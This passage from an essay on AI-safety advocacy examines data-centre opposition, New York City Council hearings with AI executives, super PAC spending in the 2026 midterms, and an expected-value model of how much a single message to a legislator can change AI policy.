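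But people who oppose data centres are not necessarily concerned about AI safety. *'Playing Catch-Up'*, from the property news service Bisnow, reports that opponents have succeeded by focusing on very local quality-of-life issues. Gutierrez cites a Heatmap Pro analysis in which water came up in more than 40% of disputes, ahead of energy use and electricity prices. Developers can address these complaints without changing what they train. In King of Prussia, they offered to generate their own electricity and recycle cooling water, which would not have changed the AI risk even if the neighbours had accepted.

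Campaigners could ask data-centre opponents to support a specific AI safety bill, though nobody seems to have tested how many would agree. ControlAI's refusal to support data-centre moratoriums makes sense if its only aim is to prevent extinction, but it may be missing a good opportunity to recruit supporters. For a resident with little time, opposing a local data centre is a reasonable way to protect the neighbourhood, but it does little to make AI safer.

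### Council hearings and resolutions

City councils can also question AI companies. On 5 October 2026, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath before the New York City Council. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google executives agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena their companies. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena.

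The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, and none did. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "None of these levels is remotely acceptable." Campaigners can now quote that sworn statement whenever OpenAI releases a model. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had started the September alarm, told the council he thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI.

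The New York City Council was considering bills to make companies disclose information about their AI tools, require outside approval for AI systems the city uses, and give whistleblowers a share of fines, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* also describes a proposed "kill switch" run by the city. New York could probably control what its own agencies buy, but it would struggle to shut down a model running in another state.

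Cities have clearer authority over their own use of AI. At a Philadelphia City Council hearing on this in October 2025, officials promised guidelines for city employees by the following spring, according to PhillyVoice's *City Council committee holds first hearing on artificial intelligence use in Philadelphia* (2025). Such guidelines can protect residents from careless use of AI by a city department, but they do little to reduce the risks of frontier AI.

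There is no public evidence that either hearing changed state or national policy on AI safety. Hochul had signed New York's AI safety law ten months before the New York City hearing, and Congress passed no such law in the two months after it. Local opposition to data centres has been more successful at state level. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, welcomed $90 billion of energy and AI investment in 2025 but later tightened the rules and excluded AI projects from fast-track permits.

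A council can also pass a non-binding resolution stating its opinion. No council resolution on frontier AI appears to have changed policy elsewhere, but the campaign to freeze nuclear weapons offers a precedent. In March 1982 more than 150 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze, and the idea spread to councils across the country. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution the next year, but the Senate rejected a freeze and the United States went on building weapons. The town votes probably helped get the freeze onto the national agenda, but it is hard to say how much because about a million people also rallied in New York in June 1982.

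## Do votes, donations and campaign work change AI policy?

Elections can change AI policy by changing who writes the laws. In November 2026, two state legislators behind prominent AI laws won seats in Congress. It is less clear whether sitting politicians fear losing their jobs over AI safety, because few voters rank it among their top concerns. One person's vote, money or time matters most in primaries and state and local races, where turnout is low and campaigns are small.

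### Replacing legislators or worrying them

Voters can replace a legislator with someone who has different views. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, will enter the House in January, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. They will be two of 435 members, but they already know how to write an AI bill and what arguments the industry will make against it.

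An election can also influence legislators who keep their seats. A member who expects to lose votes by opposing AI rules may support them before anyone tries to defeat her. This works only if voters care enough about AI to change their vote over it, which political scientists call salience. A large majority in a poll may not worry a politician if few of those people would switch candidates over the issue. To use invented numbers, suppose 70% of a district's voters want strict rules and one in 100 of them would switch, which is 0.7% of all voters. If 10% oppose the rules and one in ten of them would switch, that is 1% of all voters, so the member would lose fewer votes by siding with the minority.

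Polls about people's opinions on AI give a very different impression from polls about their priorities. The Gallup result below comes from *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025), and the next two results come from *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). The exit-poll results come from *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) and the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump*.

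| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2025 | Whether government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% yes |
| NBC News, March 2026 | Whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 57% yes |
| Blue Rose Research, reported in June 2026 | How important AI is compared with other issues | 29th of 39 |
| NBC News exit poll, November 2026 | How much data centres mattered to the person's vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |
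| The same exit poll | Which of six issues is the country's most important | Economy 39%, state of democracy 33%; AI was not an option |

AI had gained importance faster than any other issue in Blue Rose's survey of more than 6,000 people. It has probably risen further since, as the survey came before the Hugging Face breach and the September warnings from Anthropic staff. The exit poll can't show how far it has risen, because voters could not choose AI as the top issue.

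Voters have punished some politicians over data centres. In Piqua, Ohio, they recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, who had approved a Meta data centre, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. In a recall, voters can judge a local decision without weighing it against the economy or their opinion of the president.

The evidence that voters punish candidates for supporting data centres is weaker in larger races. Nazzaro and Frazin report that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas announced a halt to new permits for data centres but still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium on building them. His reversal may have come too late, or data centres may have mattered little in a year when Democrats did well almost everywhere. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*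 reports an August survey in which opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%. The link remained after the researchers allowed for party and ideology. But some people may have turned against data centres because they already disliked Trump, who had praised the centres.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. If such a visible issue changed so few votes, a less familiar one, such as losing control of AI, would probably change fewer. Matsusaka found that legislators follow their own ideology more than the fear of defeat, which suggests that electing different people is a more reliable way to change policy than threatening to vote out incumbents.

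### Who spent the money, and on whom

Two networks of super PACs did most of the AI-related spending in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants a single, lighter federal law in place of state laws, while Public First wants stricter rules. Public First's leaders are two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Republican Chris Stewart. Both networks depend on money from the AI industry, and Public First's largest known donor is Anthropic.

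The donor figures below come from the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit, which published them before two of Leading the Future's races were decided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | $100 million tied to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | About $40 million from Anthropic |
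| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Among them, the most money went to Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million into her race through two campaign arms. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

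Both networks concentrated on primaries. The Intercept's analysis of election filings, cited by HR NEWS, found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future believed that money did more in primaries to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

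Many of the advertisements had nothing to do with AI. One praised a Democrat in Oregon for standing up to drug companies, and viewers would not have known that the AI industry had paid for it. This makes it hard to treat a win for either network as evidence of what voters think about AI policy.

The money did not reliably buy candidates' agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after his election. But blocking a law takes less support from legislators than passing one, so even modest goodwill could help the industry.

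Pressure from inside a company reduced the spending. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected. Matching that sum would take 250,000 people giving $100 each.

Smaller groups also took part. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by labour unions, spent more than $1 million opposing Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in California, and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana. Both candidates lost. Meta set up its own super PAC to oppose state AI regulation. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, far more than any of these groups, but mostly on matters other than AI.

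### Why did Alex Bores lose?

Alex Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the State Assembly, then ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the US House. The district is so Democratic that the primary practically decides who wins the seat. Leading the Future chose him as its first target in November 2025.

Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 11%. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Groups linked to Anthropic, together with a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, spent $18 million to $19 million supporting him.

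Bores may have lost because of Leading the Future's attacks. The race would have been roughly tied if two in every 100 voters had switched from Lasher to Bores, and $8 million of advertising could plausibly have shifted that many. Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, but Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave $10 million to help Lasher. Outside groups therefore spent about the same on each side, and much of the effect may have cancelled out.

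The attacks may instead have helped Bores by making him famous. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, also described him as far from the front-runner at that point. But Bores then campaigned for seven months and had a lot of friendly advertising, so the attacks can't account for all of his rise.

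A simpler explanation is that Lasher was the stronger candidate. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had chosen him as his successor, and Governor Kathy Hochul endorsed him. He also represented the Upper West Side, Nadler's base. Rogelberg notes that Lasher was expected to win. Bores had worked for Palantir, a data company whose contracts with immigration authorities are unpopular with many Democrats, so his opponents could attack him on something other than AI.

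Voters had little reason to choose between the two men on AI. Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data centres. In his victory speech, he told both AI companies that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you". The contest probably had more effect on who will lead on AI in Congress than on how the district's member will vote.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. If so, its main effect could be to discourage legislators from sponsoring AI bills, and bills that were never written are hard to count. At least one target, the Republican Utah state legislator Doug Fiefia, was not deterred. He refused White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PACs and won his race for the state Senate on the day Bores lost.

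### What donors and canvassers can expect

A donation may help someone get a meeting. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A liberal group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members about a bill. The researchers randomly varied whether the request described these people as constituents or as campaign donors. The member of Congress or chief of staff made time for 12.5% of the donor groups but only 2.4% of the constituent groups.

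Those percentages represent about eight and three meetings, so the true ratio is uncertain, but the difference is hard to explain by chance. The experiment doesn't show how big a donation has to be, or whether the meetings changed anyone's position. In the lobbying experiments by Camp and colleagues, a face-to-face briefing had no detectable effect on legislators' support, so a donor may get a meeting without changing the legislator's position.

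Donors also hope to change who wins. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Their best estimate was that letters, calls, visits and advertisements had no average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Contact months before the vote sometimes changed people's minds, but the effect had usually faded by election day.

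They did find that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measures. This makes sense, because most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer, while primary voters choose among candidates from the same party whom they may never have heard of. The AI super PACs' focus on primaries fits this evidence. It is less clear how much paid advertising alone can persuade voters. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising* (2020) and found that watching one moved vote choice by less than a percentage point on average. Those candidates were already famous, so advertisements for an unknown House candidate may have a larger effect.

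A super PAC linked to Leading the Future spent $877,000 supporting Al Olszewski's opponent in a Republican primary in Montana. Olszewski blamed the money for his defeat, but he lost by 30 points, and advertising usually shifts the margin by far less.

Volunteers can increase turnout more reliably than they can change minds. Before the 1998 election, Alan Gerber and Donald Green ran the classic experiment on turnout with nearly 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut. Canvassers raised turnout by almost nine percentage points among the people they spoke to at the door, while calls from a commercial phone bank did not raise it. Later experiments found smaller effects. *Field Experiments and the Study of Voter Turnout* (Green, McGrath and Aronow, 2013) puts the average effect of canvassing at about 2.5 points, or one extra vote for every 40 conversations.

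Those votes help only if the people at the door prefer the canvasser's candidate, so campaigns usually send volunteers to known supporters. Bores lost by a few thousand votes. At 40 conversations per vote, closing a gap of 3,000 votes would have taken his volunteers at least another 120,000 conversations, which is a lot for one House district. In a city council or state legislative primary decided by 100 votes, 4,000 conversations would be enough.

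### A small donation beside $117 million

The two main networks together spent about $117 million. A $50 donation to Public First would have increased its spending by less than a millionth.

A $50 donation goes further with a candidate than with a super PAC. An individual could give a federal candidate at most $3,500 per election in 2026, so even a billionaire could give directly only 70 times as much. Shortly before an election, broadcasters must also offer candidates their lowest advertising rates, which super PACs don't get.

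A donation can go even further in a state race. New York State matches small donations that residents make to participating legislative candidates in their district, at 12 to 1 for the first $50, so a resident's $50 would be worth $650 to a campaign that might spend a few hundred thousand dollars. State legislators also wrote the AI laws that companies now have to follow, and some, like Wiener and Rutinel, move on to Congress. The people who run super PACs know this too, so state races may become more expensive.

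British readers have fewer such opportunities for now, because UK law limits campaign groups' election spending and the next general election isn't due until 2029.

### AI on the ballot

Americans voted directly on data centres in 2026, but not on how companies develop frontier AI. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that later counts have raised the number of local restrictions approved on 3 November to 44, and that one small town, Harwood in North Dakota, voted in favour of data centres. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports majorities of 79% in Sunbury and 87% in Perry.

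Conserve Ohio, a volunteer group, now wants a statewide vote in 2027 on banning data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026) reports that the group had collected about 150,000 signatures in roughly seven months by mid-November. It needs signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the latest governor's race, and November's high turnout raised that number from 413,387 to more than 459,000. To qualify by the summer deadline, volunteers would have to collect signatures about twice as fast as they have so far, and some of those already collected will turn out to be invalid.

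The sponsors of a California ballot measure on children's use of chatbots shelved it before it reached voters. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had proposed rival versions and merged them in January 2026. The advocates gave up a clause that would have let families sue, leaving enforcement to the attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). The sponsors needed about 875,000 signatures to qualify the measure and said they might withdraw it if legislators acted, according to a report republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

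In September Governor Newsom signed a law, supported by OpenAI, that requires chatbot companies to assess risks and, in some cases, warn parents when a child threatens self-harm (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026). The prospect of a ballot measure may have encouraged legislators to act, but they had another strong reason: the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, had campaigned publicly, and the law is named after him. The episode also shows a risk of using ballot measures, which is that a company that can afford its own version can bargain away the strongest clause before voters see it.

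### Does campaigning make AI safety partisan?

Some people who worry about AI would prefer to keep it out of elections because they fear that if one party adopts the issue, the other will oppose it. This happened with climate change in the United States. Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright showed in *A Widening Gap* (2008) that Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely in the late 1990s to say that global warming had begun. By 2008, 76% of Democrats said so, compared with 42% of Republicans.

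Opinion on AI has not followed that path so far. In 2021 the Pew Research Center found that 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Gold reports that by 2025 the two parties were almost level, because Democrats had become more worried. The parties differ more on data centres, though majorities of both opposed having one nearby in the August 2026 survey (76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans). Because that is a different question, the gap doesn't show that the parties have moved apart on AI itself.

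Politicians are more divided than voters. Trump campaigned for data centres, and many Democrats attacked the technology industry. Voters often take their opinions from their party's leaders, so the gap between Republican and Democratic voters could widen now that Democrats credit the issue with helping them win. No poll since the election appears to have tested this.

Organisers reply that they can campaign in both parties. Public First has a Democratic and a Republican leader and supported candidates from both parties. Carson told Miller and colleagues that AI safety's popularity will force politicians in both parties to take a more critical position by 2028. But the group's Republican candidates did worse than its Democratic ones, so it may end up with allies mostly in one party.

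Even a united Democratic party would usually need four Republican votes in the Senate to pass an AI safety law. A volunteer who helps a Republican like Fiefia win a primary may therefore do more for such a law than one who adds to a Democrat's majority in Manhattan. But the volunteer would have to accept that candidate's views on everything else, and many people will reasonably refuse.

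## How much difference does one person make?

One message to a legislator almost never changes the result of a vote. According to a published model, the chance is about 1 in 17,000 in a medium-sized state and 1 in 2.2 million in Congress, and either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The message may still be worth sending, because it takes minutes and might help prevent an enormous harm. Joining a group probably does more, mainly because a group can find out which legislators are undecided and when they will vote.

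### The calculation

The expected benefit of an action is the product of three numbers:

reduction in risk = p × q × r

| Term | Meaning | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|
| p | The chance that the action changes a decision | Two experiments on state legislators' votes, but none on AI or on votes in Congress |
| q | The chance that the decision becomes a rule that works | Records of how many bills become law, but very little on whether AI laws work |
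| r | How much a working rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe | None, only expert judgement |

The value of p depends on the decision. ControlAI's British emails won roughly one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 sent, but a signature is much easier to win than a law. The record for q is discouraging, since only a percent or two of the bills introduced in Congress become law, and governors in California and New York vetoed or weakened AI bills that had passed. The value of r is a guess, because no rule has yet had the chance to prevent an AI catastrophe.

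### From a changed vote to a changed outcome

*Writing Your Representatives*, by Michael Dickens, estimates p from the New Hampshire and Michigan experiments. It assumes smaller effects than the experiments found, but the method is easier to follow using the full Michigan result.

1. Twenty-two calls made a legislator 12 points more likely to vote yes, or about 0.55 points per call.
2. Michigan has 148 legislators, so one call shifts the legislature's total vote by 0.55 ÷ 148, or about 0.004 points.
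3. That shift, multiplied by the chance that a one-point shift reverses the result, gives p. Dickens estimated this chance from congressional records, by working out what share of past votes a shift of a given size would have reversed.

(Dickens's published outline multiplies by the number of legislators in the second step. This is probably a slip, since it would make a single call almost certain to change the result.)

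| | Michigan | California | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per changed outcome, median | 17,000 | Not given | 2.2 million |
| Mean | 15,000 | Not given | 1.9 million |
| 90% interval | 6,200 to 130,000 | Not given | 810,000 to 17 million |
| Cost per changed outcome, median | $440,000 | $3.1 million | $58 million |
| Mean | $130,000 | $930,000 | $17 million |
| 90% interval | $31,000 to $3.8 million | $220,000 to $27 million | $4 million to $500 million |

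The costs are mostly the value of the writers' time. The means look better than the medians because they give more weight to the possibility that messages work very well. Dickens thinks the mean is the right figure in principle, but it bothers him that an action then looks more attractive the less anyone knows about it.

Giving every Michigan legislator 22 calls would take 3,256 calls. If it takes an average of 17,000 messages to reverse one result, those calls would have about a 19% chance of doing so. This estimate may be too optimistic because it depends on votes in Michigan being as close as votes in Congress.

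Dickens converted the Michigan estimate to one for Congress by multiplying it by about 34, the ratio of the populations, and then doubling it because Congress gets more attention and probably more mail per person. That makes a factor of 68, but the published figures differ by a factor of about 130, so the model must include another adjustment that the article does not explain. A bigger problem is that the model includes no added uncertainty for the step from a state to Congress, which no experiment has tested. The top of the 90% interval is 21 times the bottom for both Michigan and Congress.

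Dickens also warns that the model applies only to campaigns of a normal size. In the model, 19,000 messages have a 1% chance of changing a vote in Congress, but this doesn't mean that 1.9 million would be certain to change one.

### Which assumption matters most?

Each message may have a smaller effect than in the model. Matsusaka examined 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws and found that the votes matched majority opinion in the district 66% of the time, and that the legislator's own ideology explained most of them. If legislators vote mostly by ideology, calls can change only a few of the remaining votes. If the true effect is a quarter of the one in the model, a campaign needs four times as many messages.

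Later messages may also add nothing. In Michigan, 65 calls worked no better than 22, so a campaign that makes 65 calls to each legislator may be wasting two-thirds of them. But the first few calls would then matter more. If the first call produced the entire effect of the 22, its effect would be 22 times the average, and its chance of changing the outcome would rise to about 1 in 800.

A message competes with more others on a major national issue. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, expects smaller effects on publicised and polarising subjects. The model therefore doubles the number of messages needed in Congress. For AI after the autumn of 2026, a factor of ten is at least as defensible.

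| Assumption | Michigan | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| As published (median) | 17,000 | 2.2 million |
| Each message has a quarter of the effect | 68,000 | 8.8 million |
| Only 22 in every 65 messages count | 50,000 | 6.5 million |
| Attention to the issue raises the number tenfold, not twofold | Does not apply | 11 million |
| All of these together | 200,000 | 130 million |

The last figure is about one message from every second American adult.

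How close the vote is matters more than any of these. Suppose a bill is one vote short in a state chamber and one member is undecided. If 22 calls make that member 12 percentage points more likely to vote yes, each call adds about a 1 in 180 chance that the bill passes, more than 90 times the published average. If the bill is certain to pass or fail, a call can't change the outcome. In May 2025, one switched vote in the House would have defeated the budget bill containing the ban on state AI laws, though party leaders often hold a few votes in reserve, so the vote may have been less close than it looked. No number of calls could have changed the outcome of the Senate's 99–1 vote to remove the ban.

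The model also assumes that a vote takes place. The main AI bills in Congress have had no floor vote, so a message about them can at best make one more likely, perhaps by changing what a member pays attention to. *How constituent contact matters in the U.S. Congress* (Miler, 2013) uses interviews with more than 80 House members and senior staff to study how contact shapes members' views of their districts and what they then work on. A model that counts only votes leaves out any such benefit, though interviews are weaker evidence than an experiment.

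### Can such a small chance matter?

A single message almost never decides anything, but the rare cases where one does can justify the rest. Suppose an office adds AI to its weekly report once 20 people have written about it. A writer who doesn't know the count might have a 1 in 20 chance of sending the message that puts AI in the report, and that message would have the full effect of all 20. On average, then, each message has a twentieth of that effect. The argument fails if the writer knows that the office is nowhere near 20 messages.

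A small chance of preventing something terrible can be worth a lot. Suppose a changed vote in Congress has a 20% chance of producing a rule that works, and the rule would cut the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Both numbers are invented. With the published figure for Congress, the benefit of one message is:

1/2,200,000 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 1 in 11 billion

Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so the message would save 0.7 lives on average. With the pessimistic figure of 130 million messages, it would save about one-eightieth of a life, which is still a lot for half an hour's writing.

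Readers have reason to be suspicious of these results, because multiplying eight billion by almost any guess gives an impressive number. Someone who thinks the rule would do a thousandth as much good will calculate a thousandth of the benefit, and no data show who is right. If p, q and r could each be ten times too high or too low, the product could be off by a factor of 1,000 in either direction.

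The errors may not cancel out either, because the people who build these models usually care about the cause. *The 0.7 campaign appears higher impact than we expected* describes a British campaign against a cut in overseas aid. The government kept the cut, but the campaigners used their own model to estimate that their donors had done roughly as much good as donors to a charity recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. They may be right, since the government had to fight harder than many people expected. But they warned that a self-assessment could be biased, and a method that can rate a failed campaign this highly needs independent checking. Comparing many actions makes the problem worse, because the highest-ranked action is often the one whose benefits were most overestimated.

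Dickens defends acting on one's best guess in an August 2026 post on his blog, Philosophical Multicore. That is sensible for a five-minute call, since any other use of the five minutes also involves guesses. A best guess is a much weaker reason to give up a job or a large part of one's savings.

### Would the time or money do more elsewhere?

The model's costs come to about $26 per message. GiveWell has estimated that its top charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so a $26 donation would save about 0.005 lives. If q is 20%, a message to Congress does more good than that donation if the rule would cut the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 140,000 on the published figures, or 1 in 2,400 on the pessimistic ones. Someone who thinks the AI Kill Switch Act would reduce the risk by less than that would do more good by giving the money to charity, unless they also value the Act's effect on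 smaller disasters.

Form messages take about a tenth as long as personal letters, so they do more good per hour if they have more than a tenth of the effect. Dickens is confident that personal letters are more influential, but he doesn't know which kind is the better use of time.

Other political work might achieve more. Dickens would rather spend $30 million on passing a federal version of SB 53 or the RAISE Act than on extra research into making AI systems safe, though he doesn't call it an obvious choice. He reviewed 34 areas of AI safety work for the research group Rethink Priorities, whose summary lists policy advocacy among the neglected ones. That is a reason to expect good opportunities in policy advocacy, but it doesn't show that the available ones work.

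Professional lobbying is one alternative. *Informational Lobbying*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the American car industry spent only $70 million on lobbying in 2019, when the market for new vehicles was worth nearly half a trillion dollars. Lobbying could be a cheap way to influence decisions worth billions, though car companies would presumably spend more on it if it were that effective. Camp and colleagues found no detectable effect in their four experiments, but Dickens points out that the lobbyists in them contacted legislators only once or twice, whereas lobbying usually relies on long relationships.

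Donors can also support a candidate. In October 2025 Eric Neyman published a model of how donations would change Alex Bores's chance of winning his congressional primary, and *Epistemic Spot Check* set out to check it. Bores lost, but one defeat does not refute an estimate of how much donations would improve his chances. This model had an advantage over the one for messages because a primary has a fixed date and a definite result.

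A five-minute call usually takes time that would otherwise have gone to something unimportant, so the caller gives up almost nothing. People who plan to give several hours a week or several thousand dollars have much more reason to consider what else they could do with that time or money.

### What if the rule does harm?

So far r has been positive, but a rule can also raise the risk. A weak federal law could block stronger state laws, and a badly drafted pause could stop a company from fixing a safety flaw in a model already on sale. Dickens, who supports a pause, argued on Philosophical Multicore in September 2026 that it would probably end too early to prevent catastrophe.

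Suppose a rule has a 70% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 30% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is then 40% of what it would be if the rule were certain to lower the risk. If the chances are even, the expected benefit is zero, and recruiting more supporters achieves nothing on average.

Doing nothing supports the current policy, which could be the more dangerous choice. Someone calling Congress can reduce the chance of doing harm by asking for a change that would help whichever of several views of the danger is right, such as faster reporting of serious incidents. They can also support a bill on the condition that Congress fixes a specific clause. But someone who can't tell whether a bill would help has no good reason to campaign for it.

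### Acting alone or with others

Someone who persuades another person to write roughly doubles their own effect. In *Reaching across the aisle*, Page and Ruebeck (2023) gave 25,000 Americans recruited online chances to email Congress about climate change. Some saw an invitation from a Democrat who had already sent an email, which made liberals 5.8 percentage points more likely to write and conservatives 2.1 points more likely.

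If ten liberals see an invitation, about 0.6 of them will write who otherwise would not have. One email and ten invitations therefore produce about 1.6 emails. If every recruit also invited ten people, the total would be:

1 + 0.58 + 0.58² + … = 1/(1 − 0.58) ≈ 2.4

Recruiting at this rate more than doubles one person's effort, but it doesn't start a movement that grows by itself, which would require each person to recruit at least one other person.

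The chance to invite others also motivated the senders. Democrats were 16 percentage points more likely to email Congress when told that doing so would send invitations to up to ten people. Page and Ruebeck told a third group that the ten people would hear about the sender's email only after making their own decisions, when it could no longer influence them. Comparing the groups showed that only about 3 of the 16 points came from wanting to influence others. Most of the increase seems to have come from the pleasure of being seen to act, which a campaign can use just as well.

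These figures may be too high for AI campaigns, because everyone in the study already believed that humans cause climate change and could send the email from inside a survey. They may also be too low, because the invitations came from strangers. In *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (2012), Robert Bond and colleagues showed randomly chosen Facebook users a message about voting that included pictures of friends who had voted. They estimated that the message produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' influence on their friends, mostly close ones.

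Page and Ruebeck also found that Democrats preferred to invite liberals, because they correctly expected conservatives to respond less. This can be a mistake when a bill needs votes from both parties. Inviting a liberal produces 2.8 times as many emails as inviting a conservative, so inviting a conservative is better if each email from a conservative is worth more than 2.8 times as much. That could be the case if a Republican senator is undecided and every Democrat already supports the bill. The partisan gap may also be smaller for AI, since voters in both parties worry about it.

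Groups also keep people involved after their first action. Hahrie Han's *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* (2016) reports three field experiments in which people did more for an organisation when it treated them as part of a relationship instead of just sending requests. A member who writes once a month and invites ten liberals each time would produce about 19 emails a year, while someone who writes once and stops would produce one. But 12 messages from one person to the same office probably count for less than 12 from different people, so repeated effort helps most when the group moves from one decision to the next.

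Good timing could be worth far more than extra recruits. Page and Ruebeck's invitations turned one email into 1.6, while a call about a vote that one undecided member will settle could be 90 times as valuable as the average call. Few people have time to follow committee schedules and count votes, but a group needs only one person to do it. A newcomer could ask how a group chooses its targets before giving up an evening a week. If it sends everyone the same form message whatever is happening in the legislature, it offers little that a person couldn't do alone.
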